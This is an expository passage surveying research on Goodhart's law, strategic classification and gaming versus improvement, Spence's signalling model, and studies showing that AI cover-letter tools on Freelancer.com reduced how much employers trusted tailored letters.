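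El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied other kinds of noise. They write M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between the proxy M and the goal G, and mostly assume that ξ is independent of G. They then select the candidates with the highest M and examine how the correlation between M and G within this group changes as the selected fraction shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation falls to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

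The outcome depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. Such values become rare much faster in a Gaussian distribution than in a power law, where the probability of exceeding x falls only as a power of x.

| Goal | Discrepancy | Effect of ever stricter selection on M |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Correlation falls slowly towards 0; the goal keeps rising |
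| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches 0; the goal levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Correlation becomes negative |

The correlation between score and goal can become negative among candidates who pass a high cut-off. For example, if two candidates pass with goal values of 0.9 and 0.1, the weaker one needed a larger discrepancy between score and goal. If discrepancies follow a power law, candidates who need a larger one also exceed the cut-off by more on average, so the weaker candidate probably has the higher score. If discrepancies follow an exponential distribution, the average excess is the same for everyone, so the score doesn't help predict the goal among candidates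 who passed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit from the heavy-tailed cases. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive. Even with a correlation of 0.9, one should by this rule select no fewer than the top 49 percent. Selecting only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule should not be applied everywhere. For World A's correlation of 0.71 it gives 100 percent, which would rule out any selection, although stricter selection there keeps raising average skill. An institution therefore needs to know about the tails as well as the correlation, but its records contain few extreme cases to learn from. The tails matter most when optimisation goes very far, as it can when developers train a language model against a reward model, a learned score for its answers.

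Independence is a strong assumption. In hiring, it would mean that people's ability to inflate their counts is unrelated to their skill. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which analyzes the same kind of sum, found the assumption implausible because a proxy typically behaves differently in different domains.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. They found the same qualitative behavior when the two are jointly Gaussian and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between proxy and goal still goes to zero, and the goal still rises without limit. They call this case benign.

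The outcome is much worse in their heavy-tailed example, where the goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the largest discrepancies tend to go to candidates with the lowest goal values. As the cut-off m rises, the average goal value among those who pass falls towards zero, its minimum. This average is approximately (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and a larger b means a thinner tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that the goal therefore falls faster when the tail is thinner, the reverse of what one might expect from the independent case.

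However, that comparison holds the cut-off fixed. The fraction of candidates who pass is also approximately (η/m)^(b−1), so a thinner tail means far fewer pass. Among equally selective rules, the thickness of the tail hardly matters, and the top 1 percent have an average goal of about 0.01 in every case. The harm comes from the link between low goals and large discrepancies. Majka and El-Mhamdi built that link into the example, so it proves that strict selection can be disastrous but not that this is common.

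These theorems all concern the joint distribution of goal and proxy, whatever its causes. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, concludes that a model that learns from causally structured data but ignores that structure ends up with a proxy that diverges from the true goal. The paper distinguishes three structures: an ordinary confounding factor, a new one called "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each contains a goal, a proxy and the features from which the model learns, and some also contain hidden variables. In the hiring example, love of programming is an ordinary confounding factor because it is the hidden common cause of contributions and skill.

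### Must a target spoil a measure?

Strathern's version of the law is false if taken literally. In World B, the company makes contributions a target, and they become a better measure of skill. Even in World A, contributions remain a good measure if all applicants find it equally easy to add them.

Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend" to collapse, which allows for such exceptions. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a survey of similar failures in neuroscience, economics and ecology, also describes a pressure that tends to make a proxy worse, and notes that the divergence is often only partial. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that there is no Goodhart effect without substantive extra assumptions. Its example is the old story of Soviet factories that had to meet a target for the number of nails and made many tiny, useless ones. The output's value depends on the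 nails' number, size and strength, but the target covered only the number. A factory could have met it with more nails of the usual size, but tiny ones take less metal, just as running a script takes an applicant less time than writing code.

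## Telling gaming from improvement

Early work on strategic classification, including the original model of Hardt and colleagues, treated every response to a decision rule as gaming. It would treat an applicant who writes more code the same as one who runs a script. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, describes how later researchers also accounted for beneficial changes. For example, a borrower who pays off debt becomes more creditworthy, while one who only opens more credit card accounts does not.

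Other responses are harder to classify as gaming or improvement. Miller and colleagues ask whether employees become more productive when their employer rewards punctuality. The evidence they cite suggests that they don't, though the idea sounds plausible. Miller and colleagues wanted to define gaming and improvement without relying on intuition about what counts as honest work.

### A counterfactual for each person

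Their definition treats a person's response to a decision rule as an intervention on her own features. The aim is to find what her outcome would be if she changed her features from x to x′. Her original features still matter because they carry information about her, so one first uses x to update the probabilities of everything the model leaves out. One then replaces the equations for the features she changes and recalculates the outcome.

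Suppose an applicant in World A has 20 contributions (X = −2) and adds 40 more, so that X′ = 2. Her expected skill stays at −1, the average for programmers who start with 20 contributions, because the equation for skill in World A does not contain contributions. The company's rule predicts a skill of 1, the average for past programmers with 60 contributions. The ordinary intervention E[Y | do(X = 2)] gives 0, which is the average skill if everybody had 60 contributions, not her expected skill. In World B she also starts at −1, but the extra contributions add 2, so she ends at 1, as the rule predicts.

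Averaging over everyone gives the improvement that a rule f brings about:

I(f) = E_x( E[Y_{X := Δ(x, f)} | X = x] ) − E[Y].

Here Δ(x, f) stands for the features that a person who starts from x presents in response to f. The inner expectation is the counterfactual just described, and the outer one averages it over people's starting features. Miller and colleagues say that the rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise.

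The formula has the same form as the average effect of a medical treatment, with exposure to the rule as the treatment. In the worked example, I(f) is 0 in World A, 1 in World B, and 0.5 in the mixed case where a unit of contributions adds 0.25 to skill. I(f) is difficult to measure because everyone is treated once the company publishes its rule, which leaves no untreated group for comparison.

The labels "gaming" and "improvement" depend only on whether I(f), the average change, is positive. A rule that nobody responds to has an I(f) of 0, so by this definition it incentivises gaming. A rule that raises the skill of half the applicants by 2 and lowers that of the other half by 1 counts as bringing improvement. Miller and colleagues also define I(f; x), the improvement among people who start with features x, which can reveal such differences. As an example of how people can get worse, *PAC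 Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes athletes who train for strength because a selection rule measures it, and lose some of the endurance that the selectors actually wanted.

### Improvement through a non-causal feature

It is tempting to conclude that a rule with only non-causal inputs must lead to gaming. Miller and colleagues disprove this with a small example, which translates easily into hiring. Let P be the amount that an applicant practises, and suppose that

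P := U_P, Y := P + U_Y and X := Y + U_X,

with independent noise terms of variance 1. Practice makes people skilled, and skilled people contribute more. The company pays one unit of salary for each unit of contributions X and ignores practice. Changing practice by p and contributions by x costs an applicant

½(k₁p² + 2mpx + k₂x²), where k₁k₂ − m² = 1.

The number m measures how the two activities interact. If m is negative, doing both takes less effort than doing each separately, perhaps because people who practise have more code worth publishing. If m is positive, doing both takes more effort, perhaps because both activities use the same free evenings.

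An applicant maximises x minus this cost. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives k₁p + mx = 0 and mp + k₂x = 1, and the solution is p = −m and x = k₁. Each unit of practice adds a unit of skill, so I(f) = −m. The cases below all have k₁ = 1.

| | m = −1, k₂ = 2 | m = 0, k₂ = 1 | m = 1, k₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in contributions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost to the applicant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
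| Change in practice | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Change in skill, I(f) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The rule and the causal graph are the same in every column, and the company sees the same rise in contributions. But when m is 1, applicants become less skilled because they give up practice to publish more. When m is −1, they become more skilled. Adding a unit of contributions without practising would cost them 1 instead of 0.5, so they practise even though the company doesn't reward it. Whether a rule leads to improvement therefore depends on people's costs as well as on what causes what.

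In this example the applicant sets her contributions directly, so the cost function has to capture any help she gets from being more skilled. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) puts that link in the causal graph instead, so effort spent on one feature also changes the features downstream of it. Suppose a unit of practice leads to w more units of contributions. If costs are proportional to effort, an applicant puts all her effort into whichever activity raises her score most per unit of cost. If practice costs 3 per unit and scripted contributions cost 2, she practises only if w is above 1.5. If the company makes scripts harder to use, raising their cost to 4, she practises whenever w is above 0.75.

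*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites earlier work for the general condition that a rule can encourage improvement only when some way of improving gains people more for the same effort than any way of gaming. The paper argues that classifiers (rules that make yes-or-no decisions) can be designed to bring improvement in the long run even when that condition fails.

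Applicants may also be unsure how much practice would help them. Efthymiou and colleagues model people who have only probabilistic beliefs about the strengths of the arrows or about the rule, and who want to be reasonably certain of passing. In a simple version, the effort a person spends on a feature is proportional to

μ / (a + bs²),

where μ is the amount she expects the feature to contribute to her score, s² is the variance of that amount, and a and b are positive and the same for all features. An applicant who knows the rule knows exactly what a scripted contribution adds to her score, but she has to guess what practice adds. Suppose that a equals b, and that a unit of practice has an expected contribution of 2 with variance 3, while a scripted unit contributes 1 for certain. She then spends half as much effort on practice as on the script, although she expects practice to help twice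 as much. Here uncertainty about the causal graph pushes people towards gaming. Efthymiou and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the undesirable features would work in the company's favour.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

A company can't avoid these questions by having software search for a rule that makes people more skilled, if the software has only past records and people's costs. Miller and colleagues call this search the good incentives problem. Given the joint distribution of features and outcomes in the records, along with the costs, the software must find a rule with I(f) above zero or report that none exists. Paying for contributions is a solution in World B, but no rule based on contributions works in World A, so there the software should report failure. Because the records and costs are the same in both worlds, the software must give the same answer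 in both and will be wrong in one.

Their main theorem extends the point to larger graphs. Suppose an analyst knows which variables are joined by arrows, but not which way the arrows point. If she had a program that always solved the good incentives problem, she could find every direction by running it once per arrow. For an arrow between V and W, she sets up a problem in which W is the outcome, changing V takes no effort, and changing anything else takes more effort than any rule's reward could justify. She also includes a copy of V's original value, so that a rule can depend on where each person started. If the arrow runs from V to W, people can raise W by changing V, and the program returns a rule that gets them to do so. If it runs from W to V, changing V has no effect on W, and the program reports failure. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as finding the directions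 of the arrows, which is generally impossible from records alone.

The proof requires that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. Miller and colleagues show that this requirement holds in a broad family of models with additive noise. The requirement fails if Y = εX, where ε has mean 0 and is independent of X. Changing X then makes Y more or less variable but leaves its average at 0, so the program would report failure even though X causes Y. The theorem also assumes bounded variables and no hidden common causes. The second assumption excludes the case where love of programming drives both contributions and skill.

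The theorem is about a program that can handle any costs, including the artificial ones in the proof. A real company deals only with its own applicants, and it might succeed by luck. If it rewards contributions in World B, people become more skilled even if no one at the company understands why. Miller and colleagues say that their results are "not hardness results per se", because they add no obstacle beyond the known limits of causal inference, and experiments can overcome some of those limits. They think that designing incentives without any causal reasoning is unlikely to succeed.

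Podimata describes designing good incentives as equivalent to identifying the causal model, but the theorem proves something weaker. As the table above shows, someone who knew the direction of every causal arrow would still need to know the sizes of the effects and how hard it is for people to change each feature. Even with complete knowledge, standard optimisation methods may not find the best rule. Efthymiou and colleagues show that when an institution wants to steer effort towards more than one feature, the average of two suitable rules can be unsuitable.

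Some models include causal knowledge implicitly. Several earlier papers assumed that the cost of a change rises with how much it improves a person's true quality, and is zero if it doesn't improve it at all. Miller and colleagues point out that such a cost function can be used to work out which features are causal. In a linear model with 20 features, an analyst could look up the cost of raising and of lowering each feature by one unit. Changing a non-causal feature costs nothing in either direction, while changing a causal feature costs something only in the direction that improves quality. These 40 look-ups would show her which features are causal and whether each effect is positive or negative, so whoever wrote the cost function must already have known this. The paper's title refers to this as causal modelling "in disguise".

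### Two kinds of shift

The theorem concerns incentives, but a lender may care only whether its predictions are right. In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Guy Horowitz and Nir Rosenfeld take accuracy as the goal. Their model includes features that cause the outcome, hidden causes of the outcome, and features that don't cause the outcome but correlate with the hidden causes. When people respond to the rule, they can change both p(x), how common each set of features is, and p(y | x), how likely each outcome is for people with those features.

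With non-causal features, both can change. People who end up at x′ may have started at different values of x, and they keep their old outcomes. The new p(y | x′) is therefore an average of the old p(y | x) over those starting values, weighted by the number of people who come from each. In World A, applicants with 60 contributions now include people who always had 60 and people who had 20 and added 40. The two groups are the same size, since 60 and 20 are equally far from the old average of 40. The first group's average skill is 1 and the second's is −1, so the average for everyone with 60 contributions has dropped from 1 to 0. The same calculation works for other counts.

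| Contributions | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill before the rule, both worlds | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Average skill after, World A | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Average skill after, World B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

In World A, applicants with 70 contributions are now less skilled on average than applicants with 50, because 88 percent of those with 70 had only 30 before the rule. With more data from after the rule, we could measure the new relation between contributions and skill precisely, but we still couldn't tell which of the applicants with 70 contributions had added 40.

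World B is an example of the other case, in which the features are causal and independent of the hidden causes. An applicant with 60 contributions has an expected skill of 1 no matter how many she started with, so p(y | x) stays the same and only p(x) changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It is a milder problem, though the company's formula may still fit poorly at counts that were rare in the old records.

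A feature's independence from hidden causes matters as much as its effect on the outcome. In the mixed case, a unit of contributions adds 0.25 to skill, but hidden causes account for half of the old slope. People who go from 20 to 60 contributions raise their average skill by 1, from −1 to 0. Average skill among applicants with 60 contributions therefore falls from 1 to 0.5, so p(y | x) has changed even though the company used a feature that affects skill.

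### When improvement makes predictions worse

An unexpected change in the outcome can make a prediction less accurate even if the change is for the better. In the worked example, the squared error after the rule is 0.5 + 8(½ − c)², where c is the skill a unit of contributions adds. If c is 1, twice the slope the company estimated, the error is 2.5, as high as in World A, although mean skill has risen by 2. This could happen if weaker programmers used to contribute more because they needed the practice, which would have made the old records understate how much people learn from contributing.

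Horowitz and Rosenfeld show in simulations that accuracy, improvement and people's welfare can diverge. They used two public datasets, but simulated people's responses and constructed the relation between features and outcomes themselves. In the spam data, they made one causal feature helpful within its usual range and harmful beyond it. A method that accounted for how people would change their features, but treated outcomes as fixed, had an estimated accuracy of 91 percent. Its actual accuracy was 84 percent, because about 7 percent of users had moved from a positive outcome to a negative one in response to its rule.

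In the data on card fraud, the paper's own method, which also models changes in outcomes, was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the method that held outcomes fixed. The share of users with positive outcomes rose by about 10 percentage points, compared with 1 under the fixed-outcome method. But users' average welfare, measured as their benefits minus their costs, was lower, at −0.48 compared with −0.16. Ordinary training, which ignored responses altogether, had the lowest accuracy, 67 percent, and the highest welfare, 0.25.

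Improvement can also make accurate decisions easier. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, note that effort on causal features can turn unqualified people into qualified ones, whereas effort on spurious features only leads an institution to accept more people it should have rejected. Attias and colleagues count errors differently in the two cases. They compare the decision on a person's new features with the person's old outcome if the person gamed the rule, and with the new outcome if the person really improved.

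Suppose a job requires 70 points on a test of ability, and applicants can study to raise their ability by up to 5 points. The company makes no errors if it sets its cut-off anywhere from 70 to 75. With a cut-off of 73, an applicant at 69 studies until she reaches 73, which makes her qualified. If she could only fake the extra points, accepting her would be a mistake. A company that learns from a limited number of cases can avoid all errors here by getting close to 70 and erring on the strict side, which it couldn't normally expect to do. However, counting only errors ignores the effort of an applicant at 71, who was already qualified but has to study to reach 73.

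Attias and colleagues also construct a case in which improvement makes learning harder. A range of qualified values contains a single unqualified point that will almost certainly be missing from the company's data. If the company accepts people at that point, every rejected person who can move may go there, and no amount of data guarantees an expected error below 25 percent. The result assumes that people who can choose between several accepted positions pick the worst one, so it shows only what is possible.

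In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, a person's new features determine her new outcome with certainty. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) allows for chance, but assumes that the old p(y | x) still holds after people respond. Someone who moves to x′ then has the same probability of a good outcome as people who were always there. Under this assumption, and some conditions on the rule and on how hard features are to change, the paper proves that a stricter rule, designed to withstand pure gaming, has no larger an error than the best rule that ignores responses. This is reassuring for a lender who doesn't know how outcomes will change, because the stricter rule is also better by construction if everyone is gaming.

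But the assumption amounts to saying that the lender is in World B. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's analysis supports the assumption when the features are causal and independent of hidden causes, but it already fails in the mixed case. Shrivastava and colleagues tested their method, which allows for improvement, on outcomes they generated from the relation they had estimated on old data, so their good results do not test the assumption. They leave causal models that separate improvement from gaming to future work.

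### Who decides what counts as gaming

Whoever writes the rule also chooses the outcome Y, which determines whether a response counts as gaming or improvement under the formula. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often express a moral judgement that gaming is bad and improvement is good, usually from the point of view of the system's operator. The people being scored may not share that view.

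A programmer in World A might have a skill of 1 but an employer who does not let her publish her code. She has only 30 contributions, so the rule predicts a skill of −0.5. If she runs a script that adds 30 more, the prediction rises to the correct value of 1. She is gaming by the definition because her skill has not changed, but she has only corrected an error that would have lowered her salary.

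Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *When Users Control the Algorithms*, found that people on Twitter tried to control the platform's algorithm for various reasons, many of them well justified. They call for clearer definitions of legitimate and illegitimate control. Van den Boom goes further in *The right to game AI-systems*, arguing that gaming in areas such as insurance, health and welfare can be a legitimate and necessary form of resistance. But gaming can harm other people as well as the institution. In World A, applicants who add contributions take jobs from equally skilled people who did not respond to the rule.

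Institutions can also object to real improvement. Efthymiou and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants patients to reduce their risk of heart disease. Diet and cholesterol both affect the risk, so a patient who lowers her cholesterol with medication has improved in the causal sense. The doctor may still prefer that she change her diet, because the drugs can have side effects. Efthymiou and colleagues therefore let the institution specify which features it wants people to change, separately from which ones are causal.

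Companies and governments often cite the threat of gaming as a reason to keep their algorithms secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even when institutions disclose a good deal about them. Secrecy can also discourage improvement, since an applicant who doesn't know which skills a company rewards has less reason to practise them.

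## Costly signals, and what AI writing tools did to cover letters

Gaming sometimes makes a signal more accurate. Take World A, where contributions reflect skill but don't build it, and suppose that skilled programmers find it easier than others to add contributions. Once the company pays for contributions, each applicant raises X by 2 plus an amount equal to her own skill. Someone of average skill then adds 20 contributions, someone one standard deviation above average adds 30, and someone one standard deviation below adds 10. The new count is

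X′ = X + 2 + Y = 2Y + U + 2.

It has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5 and a covariance of 2 with skill, so its correlation with skill rises from 0.71 to 2/√5, or 0.89. After the company lowers its intercept by 1 to allow for the average increase, its old formula has a squared error of 0.25, half what it was before anyone responded. Nobody has become a better programmer, so the response is all gaming by Miller and colleagues' definition, yet it improves the company's predictions of skill.

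If skilled programmers had found it harder to add contributions, the result could have been the reverse. For example, if each applicant raised her count X by 2 minus her skill, the new count would be U + 2, which is pure noise.

### Spence's model

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained why an otherwise useless action that takes money or effort can reveal a hidden quality. He used "signal" only for characteristics that applicants can change, such as education, and "indices" for those they can't, such as age. A signal can keep distinguishing good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones need less money or effort to send it.

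In his main example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and an employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Education doesn't affect their output. Getting an amount y of education costs the less productive workers y, in money and effort, and the more productive ones y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least y\* of education produces 2 and everyone else produces 1, and sets wages accordingly. Workers then get either no education or exactly y\*, because any other amount costs more without raising the wage.

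A worker without the education nets 1. With it, a less productive worker nets 2 − y\* and a more productive worker nets 2 − y\*/2, so only the more productive worker gets the education if y\* is between 1 and 2. If y\* is 1.5, for example, the less productive worker would net 0.5 with the education, while the more productive worker would net 1.25. The employer's belief proves right about everyone it hires, so it has no reason to change the wages.

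Education here predicts output perfectly without causing it, but only because the employer rewards education. Without the reward, nobody would get any education, so there would be no association. Under Goodhart's law, by contrast, the reward destroys the association.

The workers pay for the employer's information. Any y\* between 1 and 2 separates the two groups equally well, and a higher one just costs the productive workers more. If each group makes up half of the workers, an employer that ignored education would pay everybody 1.5. With signalling, everyone is worse off, because the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive get less than 1.5 after paying for their education.

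If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it, but the requirement could still persist. Suppose the employer believes that people without education produce 1 and that people with it are an average mix, worth 1.5. Everyone then gets the education as long as it costs less than 0.5, so the employer never sees an applicant without it who could disprove that belief.

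In this model, making a signal cheaper does not by itself ruin it. If education cost both groups a tenth as much, an employer could still separate them by asking for between 10 and 20 units instead of between 1 and 2. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, prove a general version for costs that are the product of two factors, how difficult the action is and how much it strains the person. When the action gets easier for everyone, people do more of it, and signalling uses up the same share of their gain. In a textbook case that share is half. It is smaller when better candidates have a larger cost advantage over worse ones.

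Cover letters differ from this ideal because a letter can't be more than fully relevant to a job, whereas education can go from 1 unit to 10. A writing tool may also help weak writers more than strong ones, which would remove the cost advantage.

### Quality and the ability to game

The people who find a signal cheap are often not the ones the employer wants. In their earlier paper on manipulable data, Frankel and Kartik describe each person by two numbers. Her natural action, η, is what she would do if nothing depended on it, and her gaming ability, γ, is how strongly she responds when something does. If a linear rule gives her action a weight of β, she chooses

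x = η + mβγ,

where m is larger when the stakes are higher or when the action is easier for everybody to manipulate. The shift of gb in the worked example has the same form. A high γ can mean that someone is good at gaming, but also that she has more resources, fewer scruples or a stronger wish for the reward.

An employer who sees a high x can't tell how much of it is η. When η and γ are unrelated, with standard deviations σ_η and σ_γ, the correlation between x and η is

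1/√(1 + (mβσ_γ/σ_η)²).

This falls as m rises. If everyone has the same gaming ability, σ_γ is zero and the action reveals η exactly, which is why the uniform shift in World A did no lasting harm.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) finds that when people have stronger incentives to game a measure, their actions reveal more about their ability to game it and less about what they would do without those incentives. Showing the actions to more observers can therefore leave the existing observers worse informed. If a second company starts to look at applicants' contributions, applicants have more to gain from adding them, and the first company learns less from the number of contributions.

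The table applies this to World A. The stakes are the salary the company pays per unit of predicted skill, relative to the worked example. In the two middle columns, as in that example, half the applicants respond strongly and half don't respond, regardless of skill. In the last column, skilled applicants respond more, as at the start of this section.

| Stakes | Response unrelated to skill: correlation of count with skill | Response unrelated to skill: correlation of count with ease of gaming | Response rises with skill: correlation of count with skill |
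|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Half | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| As in the example | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Double | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

When the stakes double, the count in the middle columns mostly measures who games. Whether an employer should fear higher stakes therefore depends on who responds to them, which varies by setting. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, which would make gaming ability and quality negatively related. Among students the relationship may be positive, because richer families can provide both better schooling and more help with tests.

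*Stakes and Signals*, a 2024 working paper, uses a natural experiment in Brazil in which similar students took the same standardised test, either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as the admission exam for the country's top universities. The gap in scores between students from high-income and low-income families was wider when the stakes were high, as expected if wealthier students had prepared for the test. But the high-stakes scores were also more informative about how students later did at college. Preparing for a test may draw on the same habits as studying for a degree, in which case a university has reason to care about γ as well as η. The experiment suggests that more gaming does not necessarily make a signal worse.

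### A button that writes the letter

Freelancer.com is a website where employers post short online jobs and workers around the world bid for them by submitting a price and a cover letter. Tailoring a letter to the job takes some time and attention, which conscientious workers may mind less. A tailored letter could therefore serve as a signal of the kind Spence described, even though writing it doesn't make anyone better at the work.

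On April 19, 2023, the site launched a tool that reads the job post and writes a tailored letter with one click. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many words a letter shares with the job post, giving more weight to rare words. Before the launch, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored had a 17 percent better chance of winning the job.

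Cui and colleagues estimated the tool's effect on the letters using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time among workers who gained access with the change among workers who did not. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. This part of the study covers 2.4 million bids from 18,248 workers who were active both before and after the launch and whose access didn't change in any other way. The two groups wrote similarly tailored letters beforehand, although workers with access bid more often, about 19 times per active week compared with 2.

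Access to the AI tool raised the tailoring of cover letters by 0.16 standard deviations. That average includes the many letters that workers with access wrote without the tool. The estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. Weaker writers gained the most, while workers whose earlier letters had been one standard deviation more tailored than average got about half the average benefit from access. Most users put in little work of their own, and more than three quarters of the AI-written letters were sent within a minute of the worker clicking on the tool.

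OpenAI released GPT-4, which can also write cover letters, on March 14, five weeks before the launch, and workers on the expensive plans might have adopted it more than others did. Cui and colleagues allow for such a difference but assume that it had stabilized within a month. This adjustment lowers the estimated effect of access on tailoring by about a fifth. It has a larger effect on the estimate for callbacks, which on this site are private chats that employers open with applicants. The estimated gain falls from 0.78 to 0.38 percentage points, and Cui and colleagues regard even the smaller figure as only suggestive, because modest departures from their assumptions could eliminate it.

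### What employers stopped trusting

After the launch, the association between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent, and the association between tailoring and job offers disappeared. These figures compare all bids before and after the launch, without a control group. A control group was hardly possible, because every employer now received letters that might have been written with the tool.

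Employers also discounted letters that workers had written without the tool. The association with callbacks fell by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for the rest. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, but workers who wrote their own probably got less credit for them than before. The association fell more among employers who had recently hired on the site (51 percent) than among those who had not (29 percent).

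The same pattern could have appeared without any loss of trust if employers cared only whether a letter was good enough and the tool lifted most letters over that bar, so that further tailoring stopped mattering. Cui and colleagues checked this by splitting letters into ten groups by how tailored they were. Before the launch, callbacks rose with tailoring across the whole range. Afterwards, every other group had a smaller advantage over the least tailored group than before.

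Employers turned to workers' records instead. In choosing whom to call back, they gave 22 percent more weight to a worker's reputation score, which summarises her past jobs and reviews on the site. There was no detectable increase for final offers. A record takes longer to fake than a letter, but people new to the site don't have a record.

Cui and colleagues found no visible change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. Even before the launch, tailoring accounted for only about 0.03 percent of the variation in callbacks that other characteristics left unexplained, so employers could lose most of its value without hiring fewer people.

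Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same site over a longer period, from January 2021 to July 2024, using about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications. They had a language model grade letters on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. Letters that were almost identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They then estimated how much employers would pay for a better letter by comparing its effect on the chance of being hired with the effect of a lower bid. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers would pay an estimated $25.67 more for a letter that scored one standard deviation higher, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. From late March 2024, the figure was $14.85.

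The letters' scores varied more in the later period than in the earlier one, so employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, but the difference meant less to them.

The longer record also helps show which technology was responsible. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored three points higher gave an applicant a 30 to 40 percent better chance of being hired. The advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10 percent after the site launched its own tool. Since the decline began before GPT-4 existed, neither GPT-4 nor the site's tool can account for all of it. But Galdin and Silbert estimated the advantage in two-month windows, which are too wide to separate the effects of GPT-4 and the site's tool, released five weeks apart. The 52 percent fall is best attributed to AI writing in general during those months. It may understate the total effect, because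 ChatGPT was already available throughout Cui and colleagues' baseline period.

The average number of applications per job in Galdin and Silbert's data also rose, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and an employer with twice as many letters to read may pay less attention to each.

### Whether they were right to stop

Callbacks and offers are employers' decisions, so they show how much employers trust a signal. Employers could have stopped trusting letters that still identified good workers, or kept trusting letters that no longer did. Only evidence of how the work turned out can show whether tailoring had lost its connection with ability.

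Galdin and Silbert checked whether the workers whom employers hired completed the job with a five-star rating. Among 8,185 hires before ChatGPT, each extra point on the cover letter's score was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of that result. Among 1,659 hires in the later period, the estimate was almost exactly zero. The later sample is smaller, but its margin of error is only about half a percentage point either way, which is small enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the earlier one.

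Cover letters had predicted good work because they reflected effort. Galdin and Silbert measured the time between a worker's first opening a job post and sending her application, which averaged less than a minute and a half before ChatGPT. When the same worker took longer, she wrote a more tailored letter, and workers who took longer were also more likely to do the job well. In the later period, time still predicted good work about as strongly as before, but employers can't see how long an applicant took, and they could no longer infer it from the letter. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that had taken longer scored slightly lower.

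AI-written letters may still carry a little information that the scores miss. Cui and colleagues found that when a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on one, her chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44 percent. She may have spent more time on jobs that suited her, so this doesn't show that editing itself helps.

The completion figures cover only people who got the job. An applicant hired despite a poor letter probably had something else to recommend her, which would hide part of the connection between letters and ability. Galdin and Silbert therefore think their estimate for the earlier period is too low. This kind of selection should have weakened once employers paid less attention to letters, so it probably doesn't explain why the connection disappeared.

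### Who gets the job

If employers can no longer recognise able workers, they can be expected to hire fewer of them. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, without the signal, employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. These estimates come from a simulation, not from observed hiring. The simulation uses a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT, and assumes that letters disappear and employers choose by price, reputation and a few other visible characteristics.

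Two estimates produce most of the result. Visible characteristics explain only about 3 percent of the variation in ability, so they are a poor replacement for the letters. Able workers also tend to have higher costs of doing a job (the correlation is 0.19), which puts them at a disadvantage when applicants compete mainly on price. Average wages fall by 5 percent in the simulation. Workers as a group lose 4 percent of their gains from the market, even though they no longer spend time on letters. Employers come out very slightly ahead because lower wages make up for hiring less able workers.

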